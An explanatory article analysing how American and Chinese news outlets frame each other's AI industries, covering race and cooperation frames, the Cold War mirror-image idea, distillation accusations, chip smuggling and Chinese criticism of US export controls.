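# How American and Chinese News Outlets Portray Each Other's AI Development

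## News frames, the two press systems and the idea of a mirror image

News outlets in the United States and China report extensively on each other's artificial intelligence (AI) industries, mostly portraying them as rivals. American stories about Chinese AI often describe a threat, a theft or an American lead about to disappear. Chinese stories about American AI companies, and about the American rules that keep advanced computer chips out of China, often describe an attempt to hold China back. Scholars of journalism study this coverage to see how national interest affects the news. It also matters to people who work on AI safety, because many researchers think that advanced AI could cause harm on a very large scale, through misuse or loss of human control (catastrophic AI risk), and that the two countries would have to work together to prevent it.

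In September 2026, President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to open government talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported the news for the American site Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News covered it in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), whose full headline also mentioned continuing military and trade talks. The two headlines are compatible, but Axios framed the agreement as a pause in a quarrel, while CBS framed it as a safety measure and one item on a diplomatic agenda.

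### Race, shared risk and cooperation

Researchers call this a difference of frame. A frame is the angle a news story takes, meaning the choice of what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done about it. Frame is separate from tone, so a reporter can admire a Chinese AI model and still write about it as proof that America is losing its lead.

The race frame, which some studies call the competition frame, presents AI development as a contest between countries that one will win and the other lose. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, for example, opens by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Within this frame, the problem is falling behind and the cause is the other country's ambition, but the remedy varies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the Biden administration used the race to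 justify keeping American chips from China, and how the Trump administration then used it to justify deregulation and selling American technology as widely as possible. Transformer is a newsletter on AI policy, and its article openly argues against the race story. The article discloses that the newsletter's main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risk.

The shared-risk frame presents the dangers of advanced AI as falling on all countries, whoever builds it. For example, Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, wrote about officials who ask which country is ahead: "Artificial intelligence is winning, and we're nowhere near ready for what it will bring." The cooperation frame, which the CBS headline uses, presents joint action between countries as the right response to AI.

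A news story can present AI as a shared risk without calling for cooperation, or the reverse, because the first is a diagnosis and the second a remedy. Two governments may cooperate on AI for the sake of trade, with no thought of catastrophe. Talk of danger can also lead to a call to race. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety would be for any country but the United States to set the global standard. In content analysis, researchers code texts by fixed rules so that they can count and compare what is in them. A coder who searched for the word "safety" would file Bessent's remark under shared risk, although it is an argument for winning the race.

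### The mirror image

The idea that two hostile countries might describe each other in the same terms comes from the Cold War. Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist born in Moscow, travelled in the Soviet Union in 1960 and talked with people in Russian. In 1961 he reported in the *Journal of Social Issues* that the Soviet picture of America was, almost point for point, the American picture of the Soviet Union. Each people believed that the other country was the aggressor, that its government exploited and deceived its citizens, that those citizens did not really support their government, that the government could not be trusted, and that its policy was close to madness. Bronfenbrenner relied on conversations, with no sample or counts, so his evidence could show that the resemblance existed but little about how far it went.

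Psychologists kept the phrase, and a Macmillan textbook defines mirror-image perceptions as the views that people in conflict hold of each other when each side sees itself as peaceful and ethical and the other as aggressive and evil.

Bronfenbrenner also told a story, reprinted in Residua's *Young Trees* (1983), about a class of American children who wanted to know why Russian roads had trees beside them. One child suggested that the trees stopped people from seeing what lay beyond the road, and another that planting them made work for prisoners. When asked about the trees on American roads, the children said that they gave shade and kept the dust down.

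Daniel Frei's *Perceived Images* (1986), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes the mirror image from the double standard. Frei, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, read recent official documents from the Soviet and American governments, interviewed officials in Moscow and Washington, and applied the same checklist of themes to each side. In a strict mirror image, each side claims a virtue and assigns the opposite vice to its adversary, as when each calls itself defensive and the other aggressive. In a double standard, both sides agree that they do the same thing, but each calls it good when its own side does it. For example, Soviet sources described Soviet warships in distant seas as protection for national liberation movements and American warships there as tools of subjugation, while American sources accepted the same facts but reversed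 the judgement.

Bronfenbrenner's idea and Frei's refinements of it suggest three tests for the news about AI.

The first test is whether the same accusations appear with the countries reversed. Frei found that the Soviet and American charges were "largely identical". Each government accused the other of seeking world domination, planning a pre-emptive nuclear attack, breaking agreements and distorting its opponent's image. AI coverage would pass this test if Chinese outlets accused American laboratories of the same things American outlets accuse Chinese laboratories of, but not if one press complained mainly of theft and the other mainly of obstruction. Each of those complaints can serve as the other side's excuse, but they are not mirror images.

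The second is whether each side casts itself as defensive. Frei described what he called the "bad faith model", in which nothing the adversary does can count in its favour. The United States did not attack while it had nuclear superiority, but Soviet writers attributed this to Soviet strength rather than to peaceful intentions. A news story about AI follows the same pattern if it treats a rival's restrictions as aggression and its generosity, such as the free release of a model, as a ploy.

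The third is whether the frames carry similar weight on both sides. Two newspapers can print the same accusation, one daily on its front page and the other twice a year. Frei could not test for this because he did not count how often each theme appeared. He had considered doing so but decided the result would not be worth the effort, since he wanted to know what the two views contained and how the ideas in each fit together. He did find another asymmetry. The Soviet picture of America conflicted with the Americans' picture of themselves on eleven themes, while the American picture of the Soviet Union conflicted with the Soviets' picture of themselves on only four. Frei called the analysis cursory and suggested, as one possible explanation, that Americans paid more attention to their adversary than Soviet observers did to theirs.

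There is some reason to expect unequal weight with AI too. Many American officials and company heads speak of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's main plan for the technology, does not mention AGI, and that China's economic planning agency compared AI in the *People's Daily* to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. However, the Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026 does promise to explore paths to general AI. Plans are also a poor guide to news coverage, since a government that plans calmly may still have newspapers that write angrily about the United States.

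Even if the two sides made identical accusations, one could be true and the other false. Frei warned against treating opposed views as equivalent, because the two governments in that study had a real conflict of interest that understanding would not remove. Frei also worked from government documents, not newspapers, and American and Chinese newspapers have different relationships with the state.

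### Who publishes what

The American government does not license newspapers, and it owns none of the outlets that dominate American coverage of AI. Most of that coverage comes from commercial companies that need readers and advertisers. *Digital technology races between China and the US* (Xie and Jiang, 2025) drew on earlier scholarship to describe *The Wall Street Journal* as mostly concerned with market competition from China, and *The New York Times* as more concerned with surveillance, privacy and human rights. Xie and Jiang, who work in Shanghai, analysed 2,106 reports from the two newspapers published between 2016 and 2023. They saw growing techno-nationalism, the habit of treating a country's technology as a measure of its power and security. Their sample covers Chinese digital technology in general and ends before the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous.

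Wire agencies such as the Associated Press, Reuters and Bloomberg sell their stories to other outlets. Reuters is British by origin, but American papers print its stories every day. One agency reporter's choice of angle can therefore appear in dozens of outlets, and a researcher who counts every reprint will overestimate how much American journalists agree. Partisan outlets, such as Fox News and Breitbart on the right or *The Nation* on the left, write for readers who already share a political outlook. Rivalry with China divides the parties less than most subjects, as the continuity between the Biden and Trump administrations suggests, so partisan outlets are more likely to differ over how to respond to the race with China than over whether there is one.

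Officials and companies still get their words into these outlets. Axios reporters who covered the Biden White House wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with its senior figures "came back to China". That same month Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The ad presented the race frame to the paper's readers regardless of what its reporters had written.

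In China the Communist Party supervises all news. Its propaganda department tells editors what to cover and how, publishers need a state licence, and the internet regulator keeps a list of approved sources whose news other websites may republish. Outlets serve quite different purposes within those limits.

The party press consists of outlets that the Party or the state runs. The *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and officials read it to learn the Party's position. Xinhua, the state news agency, supplies copy to papers across the country. The *Global Times*, a tabloid owned by the *People's Daily* group, is more combative and more nationalist than either. Foreign journalists quote it often, perhaps more often than its standing deserves.

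External media are the state outlets and editions made for foreign audiences, chiefly the newspaper *China Daily* and the broadcaster CGTN. They publish in English and other languages, which makes them easy for foreign scholars to collect. But they carry what the Chinese state wants foreigners to read, so a study built on *China Daily* measures a message to Americans at least as much as a message to the Chinese.

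Commercial business outlets write for investors and managers. Yicai belongs to Shanghai Media Group, a state-owned broadcaster, and covers markets and companies. Caixin has private investors and a reputation for investigative reporting. Reporters at both have a commercial reason to get the facts right about a chip shortage or a new model, because their readers may lose money if the facts are wrong. But they are not free to oppose the Party line. In 2021 the internet regulator dropped Caixin from its list of approved sources, so Chinese websites could no longer freely republish its stories.

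These differences make simple comparisons difficult. The *People's Daily* is a ruling party's organ and *The New York Times* is a private company's newspaper, so part of any contrast between them will come from that. The *People's Daily* arguably belongs beside White House statements, and Caixin beside *The Wall Street Journal*. The cruder pairing can be defended because other Chinese outlets must follow the *People's Daily* on sensitive matters, so it represents the Chinese press in a way that no American newspaper represents the American press.

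The *South China Morning Post* is a poor stand-in for the mainland press, though it appeals to researchers because it is Chinese-owned, covers technology closely and publishes in English. It is based in Hong Kong, which has its own legal system, and it developed outside the mainland's licensing rules, but Beijing has greatly tightened its control over the city since the national security law of 2020. Its readers are mostly in Hong Kong and abroad, and mainland censors block its website. Alibaba, which has owned the paper since 2016, develops some of China's leading AI models and so has a stake in how AI is portrayed. Balanced coverage of American AI in the *Post* is therefore little evidence of what mainland readers see.

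### A short timeline of the rivalry

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. *Transformer* dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that ranked the contest equal to the space race or above it.

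In October 2022, a month before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration imposed broad export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department sets technical thresholds, and a company that wants to sell China a chip above them must apply for a licence, which the department will usually refuse. The rules also cover some chips that foreign factories make with American tools or designs. Developers train large AI models on many thousands of advanced chips, so officials saw the chips as a chokepoint. According to Transformer, concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI) was part of the motive for restricting China. The concern grew among key people in the administration after ChatGPT appeared, as the ideas spread in Washington that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and that the first country to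 reach it would gain lasting dominance.

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day President Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, argued that R1 showed how close the AI race was and that the president had been right to revoke the order.

The American and Chinese leaders agreed to hold talks on AI at their September 2026 summit. The White House said that the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, and that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

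## How American outlets portray Chinese AI

American coverage of Chinese AI often tells five stories: China is catching up, its laboratories copied or stole American work, its models censor and spy, American firms are becoming dependent on those models, and smugglers are getting American chips into China. The stories differ over who is to blame, so they suggest different remedies. Several are older than the current generation of AI, and a count of newspaper articles from before DeepSeek gives some idea of how prominent the earlier versions were.

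### Coverage before DeepSeek

Xie and Jiang searched *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* for articles that mentioned China alongside terms such as artificial intelligence, big data, 5G and blockchain. After removing duplicates and irrelevant results by hand, they had 1,019 articles from the *Times* and 1,087 from the *Journal*. They classified each article by stance (positive, neutral or negative) and assigned it one of four frames, including "threat" (hacking, stolen intellectual property and military danger) and "confrontation" (trade disputes and open technological conflict).

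| Frame | *New York Times* | *Wall Street Journal* | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 396 (39%) | 615 (57%) | 1,011 (48%) |
| Threat | 278 (27%) | 251 (23%) | 529 (25%) |
| Confrontation | 274 (27%) | 185 (17%) | 459 (22%) |
| Cooperation | 71 (7%) | 36 (3%) | 107 (5%) |

The competition figure overstates how often the articles portray AI as a race between nations. When Xie and Jiang sorted the competition articles by theme, 396 were about companies fighting for markets, as Apple and Samsung do, and 611 were about competition over the technology itself. Even if all 611 described a national race, they would make up only 29% of the sample.

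The tone was milder than the frames suggest. Three-quarters of the articles were neutral, a fifth were negative and one in twenty was positive. The *Times* was negative about twice as often as the *Journal* (27% against 13%). Xie and Jiang argue that neutral coverage still works as "a strategic tool for shaping public perceptions", but this cannot be established from their counts, which could equally be a sign of restraint.

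Intellectual property theft was the main threat in only 59 articles, under 3% of the total, compared with 335 for cybersecurity or personal data. Companies were the main source of the frame in 43% of the articles and governments in 31%.

Xie and Jiang say their study covers 2016 to 2023, but their year-by-year tables stop at 2020 and account for all 2,106 articles. The figures therefore seem to cover only 2016 to 2020, the years of the dispute over the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, before ChatGPT and DeepSeek were released. Their description of the coding also includes no measure of how often two coders agreed, which matters because distinguishing "competition" from "confrontation" requires judgement.

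### China is catching up

Coverage that portrays AI as a race usually measures the gap between the two countries in months, and most often compares the contest to the space race. The Week's *Is China winning the AI race?*, a digest of commentary from about May 2025, calls AI "the space race of the 21st century". It quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu, who wrote in *The New York Times* that China was no longer far behind America. Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios wrote that America would either keep its lead or live in a world dominated by communist China, and gave this as the reason the government had little interest in regulating AI.

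The day after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios published an article under a headline to the effect that China had just erased the American lead in AI. A Chinese digest of the article, ifeng's *美媒：中国刚刚抹去了美国在AI领域的领先地位* (2026), lists the evidence. American officials and AI leaders had thought China was six to twelve months behind, and in April the US government's testing centre had put DeepSeek's latest model about eight months behind. Kimi then beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, which means writing the visible part of websites and apps. In a broader ranking of text ability, Axios compared Kimi with Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Kimi ranked higher and its price was 40% lower.

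That evidence is weaker than the headline. It shows that a Chinese model beat the best American models on one test and surpassed a slightly older American model overall. Axios added that American labs still had plenty of resources and might pull ahead again. But it also described this as a matter of survival for American competitiveness, especially as calls to regulate the most advanced models grew, and a reader could easily conclude that regulation was a luxury.

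A headline can also emphasize the AI race over the risks of AI. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story from September, has a headline that continues "China closes the technology gap with the US". This wording presents the narrowing gap as the news and the risks as background, although the summary beneath it mentions that both countries have expressed concern about AI.

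### Chinese laboratories copied or stole American work

The theft story is now mainly about distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends an American model a very large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers, which gives the new model some of the American model's abilities. The developer never obtains the American company's code or model parameters. The American companies sell the service of answering questions, and their complaint is about how the developer got access and what it did with the answers.

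In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had set up more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and prompted its Claude model more than 16 million times. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the *Global Times*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report for these figures. In June Reuters reported a letter in which Anthropic accused the Chinese technology group Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of.

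The American government joined in on 8 September, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. In *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious" extraction on an industrial scale. The agencies also said the companies used indirect routes that broke the American companies' terms of use, "likely with Chinese government awareness", a phrase that does not accuse Beijing of ordering the extraction.

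Outlets headlined these accusations differently. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026) named both accuser and accused, as did Semafor's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026), a 30 September report on OpenAI's complaint against Moonshot. In July, Fox News Radio's *China Is Ripping Off U.S. AI Companies* (Toldi, 2026) used the same 16 million exchanges, but its headline named no accuser, blamed China as a country, and called the matter a national security threat. On the conservative site Legal Insurrection, *China's Three-Front War on American AI* (Eastman, 2026) described the copying as one part of a war that also included Chinese attempts to stir up American opposition to data centres.

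Some of this contrast is between kinds of journalism as much as between left and right. Engadget and Semafor were reporting news, while Fox was promoting a talk programme and Legal Insurrection publishes commentary. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), a War on the Rocks commentary for national security professionals, uses the milder word "freeriding". Distillation is arguably closer to free riding, which means taking a benefit without paying for it, than to burglary. The title still uses "China" where "Chinese companies" would be more exact.

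Nobody has established how much of China's progress depends on copying. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, stated as a finding that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. But in October the business site EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector. Sixteen million exchanges would be evidence that the practice was extensive, but would not show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it.

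### Chinese models censor and spy

Older stories about the danger of Chinese technology focused on devices. Xie and Jiang analysed, among other cases, a 2016 *New York Times* report about Adups, a Shanghai company whose software came installed on some Android phones and sent users' text messages, contacts and locations to China. Newer stories focus on AI models that Americans choose to download, and often describe them as a gift that hides an enemy. In *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse*, published in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, Raleigh (2026) warned that cheap Chinese models would bring dependency, censorship and political leverage over the West.

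This story combines worries about data and censorship, which have different answers. Someone who uses a chatbot hosted in China sends their words to China, but a company that downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can keep its data on its own machines. The Indian news agency IANS reported in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) that the House committees accepted this point, saying that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company runs the models on American servers. Running a model locally is less effective against censorship, because the model keeps what it learned in training wherever it runs.

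Conservative commentators also disagree about how much control the Communist Party has. Raleigh treats open models as a tool of Beijing. Two months later, in *Hey, Xi — Good Luck Keeping AI on a Communist Leash* on PJ Media, Green (2026) presented powerful open-source AI as hard for Xi to control. Both views can be right only if the Party can steer models abroad despite being unable to manage them in China.

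The House report's strongest evidence of danger concerns cyberattacks rather than spying or censorship. The chairmen described break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also said that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that anyone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. The chairmen presented these dangers as reasons to fear China, but they come from releasing powerful models to everyone and would threaten Chinese banks too.

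### American firms are becoming dependent

The dependence story is the most flattering to Chinese developers, because it begins with Americans preferring their product. The House chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, both Republicans, published their report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. They found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that no American developer offered an equivalent at the same price. The report presents this as a sensible purchase, but the headline of the press release, House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), makes the customers sound almost like a drug dealer's victims.

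*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), on the cybersecurity news site The Record, focuses on the American companies. The article follows the report closely, repeating the chairmen's comparison with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers whose products Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. It also quotes their line that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap", which combines the catching-up story with the theft story. The only outside expert quoted, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, agrees with the report. The companies named in the report had not responded to Smalley's questions.

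IANS reported details that complicate the comparison with Huawei. The home-rental company Airbnb uses Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, but these are customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen that run on servers in the United States. The food-delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one embedded in a larger system would take six months. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them.

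A network operator needs Huawei for spare parts and updates, but a company that has downloaded a model keeps it whatever Beijing does next, though it might lose access to the next version. The chairmen argued for the opposite conclusion on the grounds that a model that engineers have adapted, renamed and built into other products is harder to trace than a radio on a mast. They also reported that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms.

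The report's twelve recommendations fit the view that the US lacks a competing product. They include an American programme to build open-weight models, a record of which models each system contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. Most companies could still use Chinese models under these recommendations.

### Smugglers are getting American chips into China

In stories about chip smuggling, the main suspect is often American. Lawmakers suspect that Chinese companies get round export controls by obtaining Nvidia's advanced chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia or by using them remotely in foreign data centres. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage", which framed the subject as a race. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*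 (2026) reported that Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. He maintained that the company had complied with the rules.

Most of the reporters' language came from the senators. In *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Mollman (2026) of *Newsweek* quoted the Republican chairman, Tim Scott: "Profit will never come before patriotism." Scott compared the trade to an open door that someone must lock before throwing away the key. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), in Tech Policy Press, shows the leading Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asking how Huang had raised profits by endangering national security, "and why our government let him do that." Both parties wanted stricter enforcement, although Warren also criticized the Trump administration.

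Headlines about the Jensen Huang hearing grew more dramatic as the day went on. By the next morning, *Newsweek* had updated its article and replaced the sober title with one about seven "bombshell moments" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* also focused on the confrontation. This coverage mentions China mostly as a destination for chips, and no Chinese company or official took part in the hearing.

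*Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), in Singapore's *Straits Times*, reported that Huang blamed a complicated supply chain and told the senators that America must win the global AI race. He and the senators disagreed about whether selling more chips helps America win, but none of them questioned the idea of an AI race.

### Does the race story draw on older anti-Asian imagery?

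Kerry McInerney, a researcher on AI and ethics, argued in 2024 that American talk of an AI arms race revives old racial fears of Asia. McInerney collected articles in 2022 and 2023 as a research fellow at the AI Now Institute, an organisation critical of big technology companies. McInerney found them through daily Google alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition", chose the relevant ones by their headlines, and analysed their language.

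The political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted in 1993 that future conflicts would be between civilisations, and McInerney finds this idea in commentary on AI. One writer traced China's advantage to Confucius, and an American general suggested that the United States would use AI more ethically because it is a Judeo-Christian society. Attributing the difference between the countries to ancient culture makes negotiation look pointless.

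McInerney connects the coverage to two older patterns. The "Yellow Peril" was the European and American fear that Asian peoples would overrun the West. "Techno-Orientalism" refers to Western anxiety about Asian technology, which focused on Japan in the 1980s. McInerney calls their combination in the AI race the "Yellow Techno-Peril".

On this account, the harm falls on people of Asian descent. In 1982 two men in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death, blaming him for the jobs American car workers had lost to Japanese competition. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, and *MIT Technology Review* found that 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

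The articles from 2025 and 2026 support some of this. The Fox and Legal Insurrection headlines treat several competing companies as a single actor called China, which is a mild form of the merging that McInerney describes. Words such as "addicted" and "Trojan horse" imply cunning, an old stereotype. The headlines and quotations above give less support to McInerney's claim about civilisations, since they don't mention Confucius or contrast East and West as cultures. Their insults are political, such as "Communist leash", and an American newspaper could have used them about Moscow in 1960.

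McInerney answers that race works as a structure of power and does not depend on what individual writers believe or say. But this makes the claim hard to test, since a hostile headline then counts as evidence whether or not it mentions culture. A fairer test would compare coverage of similar accusations against companies from different countries. McInerney's case would be weaker if American outlets also referred to a French laboratory that distilled Claude as "France". Some of the hostility also has a simpler explanation, which is that the American agencies made specific accusations against named companies. Such an accusation can be true even when the words around it carry a stereotype.

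The Huang hearing comes closest to McInerney's pattern. Jensen Huang is an American born in Taiwan, and much of the coverage concerned a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He disputes this. A story about a Chinese woman, a secret affair and stolen technology resembles spy fiction, and Scott's talk of patriotism raises doubts about loyalty. Still, Warren told the committee that the affair was not the main question, and senators might well have questioned any chief executive whose chips had reached China. Without a comparable case involving an executive of European descent, it is unclear whether the hearing fits the pattern.

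### American reporting that questions the race

Some coverage questions the race story. The digest in The Week asks whether China is "playing a different game", and quotes Karson Elmgren of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who said that the Chinese government cares more about growth and industrial upgrading than about machines that surpass people. Transformer's history of the race idea goes further and asks who profits from it. On the British-owned technology site TechRadar, Collins (2026), in *It's hard to feel sorry for AI companies*, turned the theft charge back on the American companies, describing distillation as a taste of their own medicine.

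Such doubts appear to be uncommon. None of the American news reports named above expresses doubt that the two countries are in a race, though they differ on who is ahead, who cheated and who let it happen. These reports are not a random sample, so they cannot show what percentage of coverage expresses such doubts. The nearest figure comes from Xie and Jiang, who found that 5% of articles were framed as cooperation. Only a dozen of those concerned joint work on technology policy, and they predate the present rivalry over AI.

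Scepticism also tends to appear in newsletters, digests and opinion columns, which fewer people read. The wire agencies, which reach the most readers, are more likely to include the other side's reply. Chan's report on the distillation advisory opens with China's denial and later quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, calling on all parties to strengthen cooperation on AI.

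## How Chinese outlets portray American labs and export controls

In their coverage of American AI, Chinese outlets mainly accuse Washington of trying to hold China back and some American labs of helping it do so. Chinese writers also say that export controls will hurt the United States more than China, that the leading American labs are closed and greedy, that the theft allegations are slander, and that China will be a more generous partner to poorer countries.

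The party press and external media blame Washington. Business sites often repeat the accusation but give more space to what Chinese companies should do. The 2026 articles are individual examples, so they show what Chinese writers argued but not how often they argued it.

### CGTN's videos before DeepSeek

Chinese state media compared China's AI with America's long before DeepSeek became famous. Van Noort's *On the use of pride, hope and fear* (2022, in a 2024 issue of *AI & Society*) examined English-language videos that CGTN posted on YouTube between 2016 and March 2021. Van Noort searched CGTN's channel for "Artificial Intelligence", took the first 50 results, and noted which emotions the words and pictures expressed and what purpose each served.

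Some videos expressed hope, showing China as a late starter catching up with the United States. Presenters asked whether China could overtake America, but van Noort found no suggestion that one country's win would be the other's loss. One Chinese academic said that no country could ever monopolise AI. Other videos expressed pride, including those about robots, smart airports and bullet trains, and one titled "China is leading the AI technology in the world". The videos differed on whether China was behind, level with or ahead of the United States.

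CGTN often portrayed Americans as afraid. One host asked a guest whether the United States was suddenly losing confidence in itself, and presenters treated the "China threat" as an exaggeration. CGTN was also responding to accusations of theft years before DeepSeek released R1. In a 2021 video, a speaker said, "We would not copy or steal from others."

Van Noort found discussion of several AI risks, although Biały, Elliot and Meckin's *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of 251 studies, summarises the study as finding almost none. Van Noort describes debates about job losses and data privacy, and mentions of deepfakes, military uses and Stephen Hawking's warning that powerful AI could be the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. These were mostly social problems that a government could manage. One entrepreneur brought up the fear of AI getting out of control in order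 to dismiss it, saying that people had always found new jobs.

Van Noort did not count how often each emotion appeared, so the study cannot show whether pride was more common than fear. The selection of videos also depended on YouTube's search ranking.

### Small yard, high fence

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described American technology controls in 2022 and 2023 speeches as a "small yard, high fence," meaning that the United States would strictly protect a short list of technologies. He wanted to reassure companies and allies that most trade with China would go on as before.

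The Chinese version of the American slogan "small yard, high fence", 小院高墙, turns the fence into a wall. It became a stock phrase for American policy in general, and Xi told Biden in November 2024 that a major country should not behave this way. The American slogan emphasises the small size of the yard, while Chinese critics emphasise the barrier and can cite each new rule as proof that the controls were never going to stay narrow.

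Some Chinese writers use the phrase neutrally. IPP评论's *美国的对华出口限制，已经失效？* (2026), an article from a Guangzhou think tank whose title asks whether America's export restrictions have already failed, uses it as the name of Biden's strategy. Headlines about walls are more clearly critical. In August 2026 the state news site China.com.cn carried *在AI领域筑墙设垒，美国困住的是谁？* (2026), whose headline asks whom America is trapping by building walls in AI. Five days earlier it had carried *美国筑起AI墙* (2026), about an American "AI wall" that could not stop the enthusiasm for Chinese AI.

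The image of a wall presents the controls as containment, the term for America's Cold War policy of stopping Soviet expansion, and as self-defeating, because a wall can also shut in the person who builds it. The think tank's article makes the second argument by translating an analysis by Chris Clague of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. According to Clague, the American agency that enforces the controls lacks money and staff, and American firms lose revenue they could have spent on research. Huawei announced a method in May 2026 for making advanced chips without the Dutch machines that China cannot buy. Clague also thought that outside pressure had made Chinese companies more secretive, so foreigners were less able to judge how advanced the companies were.

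This does not establish that the controls have failed. Chinese chipmakers may have grown because of the controls and still be behind where they would have been with free access to Nvidia's products. Clague asked only for a fresh assessment of costs and benefits, which is more cautious than the headlines about walls. It would also be odd for Beijing to protest a control that helped China, although a rule can hurt Chinese companies for several years before it helps Chinese suppliers.

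### The plan to make countries choose

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling dozens of countries to choose between American and Chinese AI frameworks. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) covered the leak for the *Global Times*. The letter was for the 35 governments that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. Some of them also belonged to Pax Silica, an American-led group on the supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. Countries that also joined China's framework would lose their place in the American coalition.

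*China Daily* responded with an editorial, *Washington should stop creating division by coercing other nations to take sides* (2026), and the *People's Daily* website carried a *Global Times* opinion piece, *Washington's AI split strategy is already dead on arrival* (2026).

| | Qi and Yin, news report | Global Times, opinion piece | China Daily, editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | American anxiety about competition with China | Zero-sum thinking and a wish to push China out of the race | A zero-sum mindset and a wish to stay dominant |
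| Culprit | Washington, with Apple as one of the companies that suffer | Washington, as "a single hegemon" | Washington, which has also pressed countries over minerals, trade and supply chains |
| Remedy | China's own programmes for cooperation and training | Countries hedge and the policy collapses | Washington lets countries choose their partners, and the United Nations leads on governance |

The three texts blame the same party and give nearly the same cause, but they differ more in how they treat the facts. Qi and Yin quoted the letter directly, including its warning that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", and noted that it did not name China. They also repeated that Reuters did not know when the United States would send the letter or whether officials would change it first. *China Daily* kept the word "reportedly" but left out those uncertainties, and the opinion writer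 declared a policy dead before Washington had announced it.

The news report was still one-sided. Its Chinese experts all opposed the plan, and the only American defence came from the letter and an unnamed official Reuters had quoted. One of the experts, Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, said that Washington was drawing a "digital curtain" across the world. The opinion writer called it an "iron curtain". Winston Churchill made that phrase famous in 1946 to describe Soviet control over eastern Europe, so both versions compare the United States to the Soviet Union.

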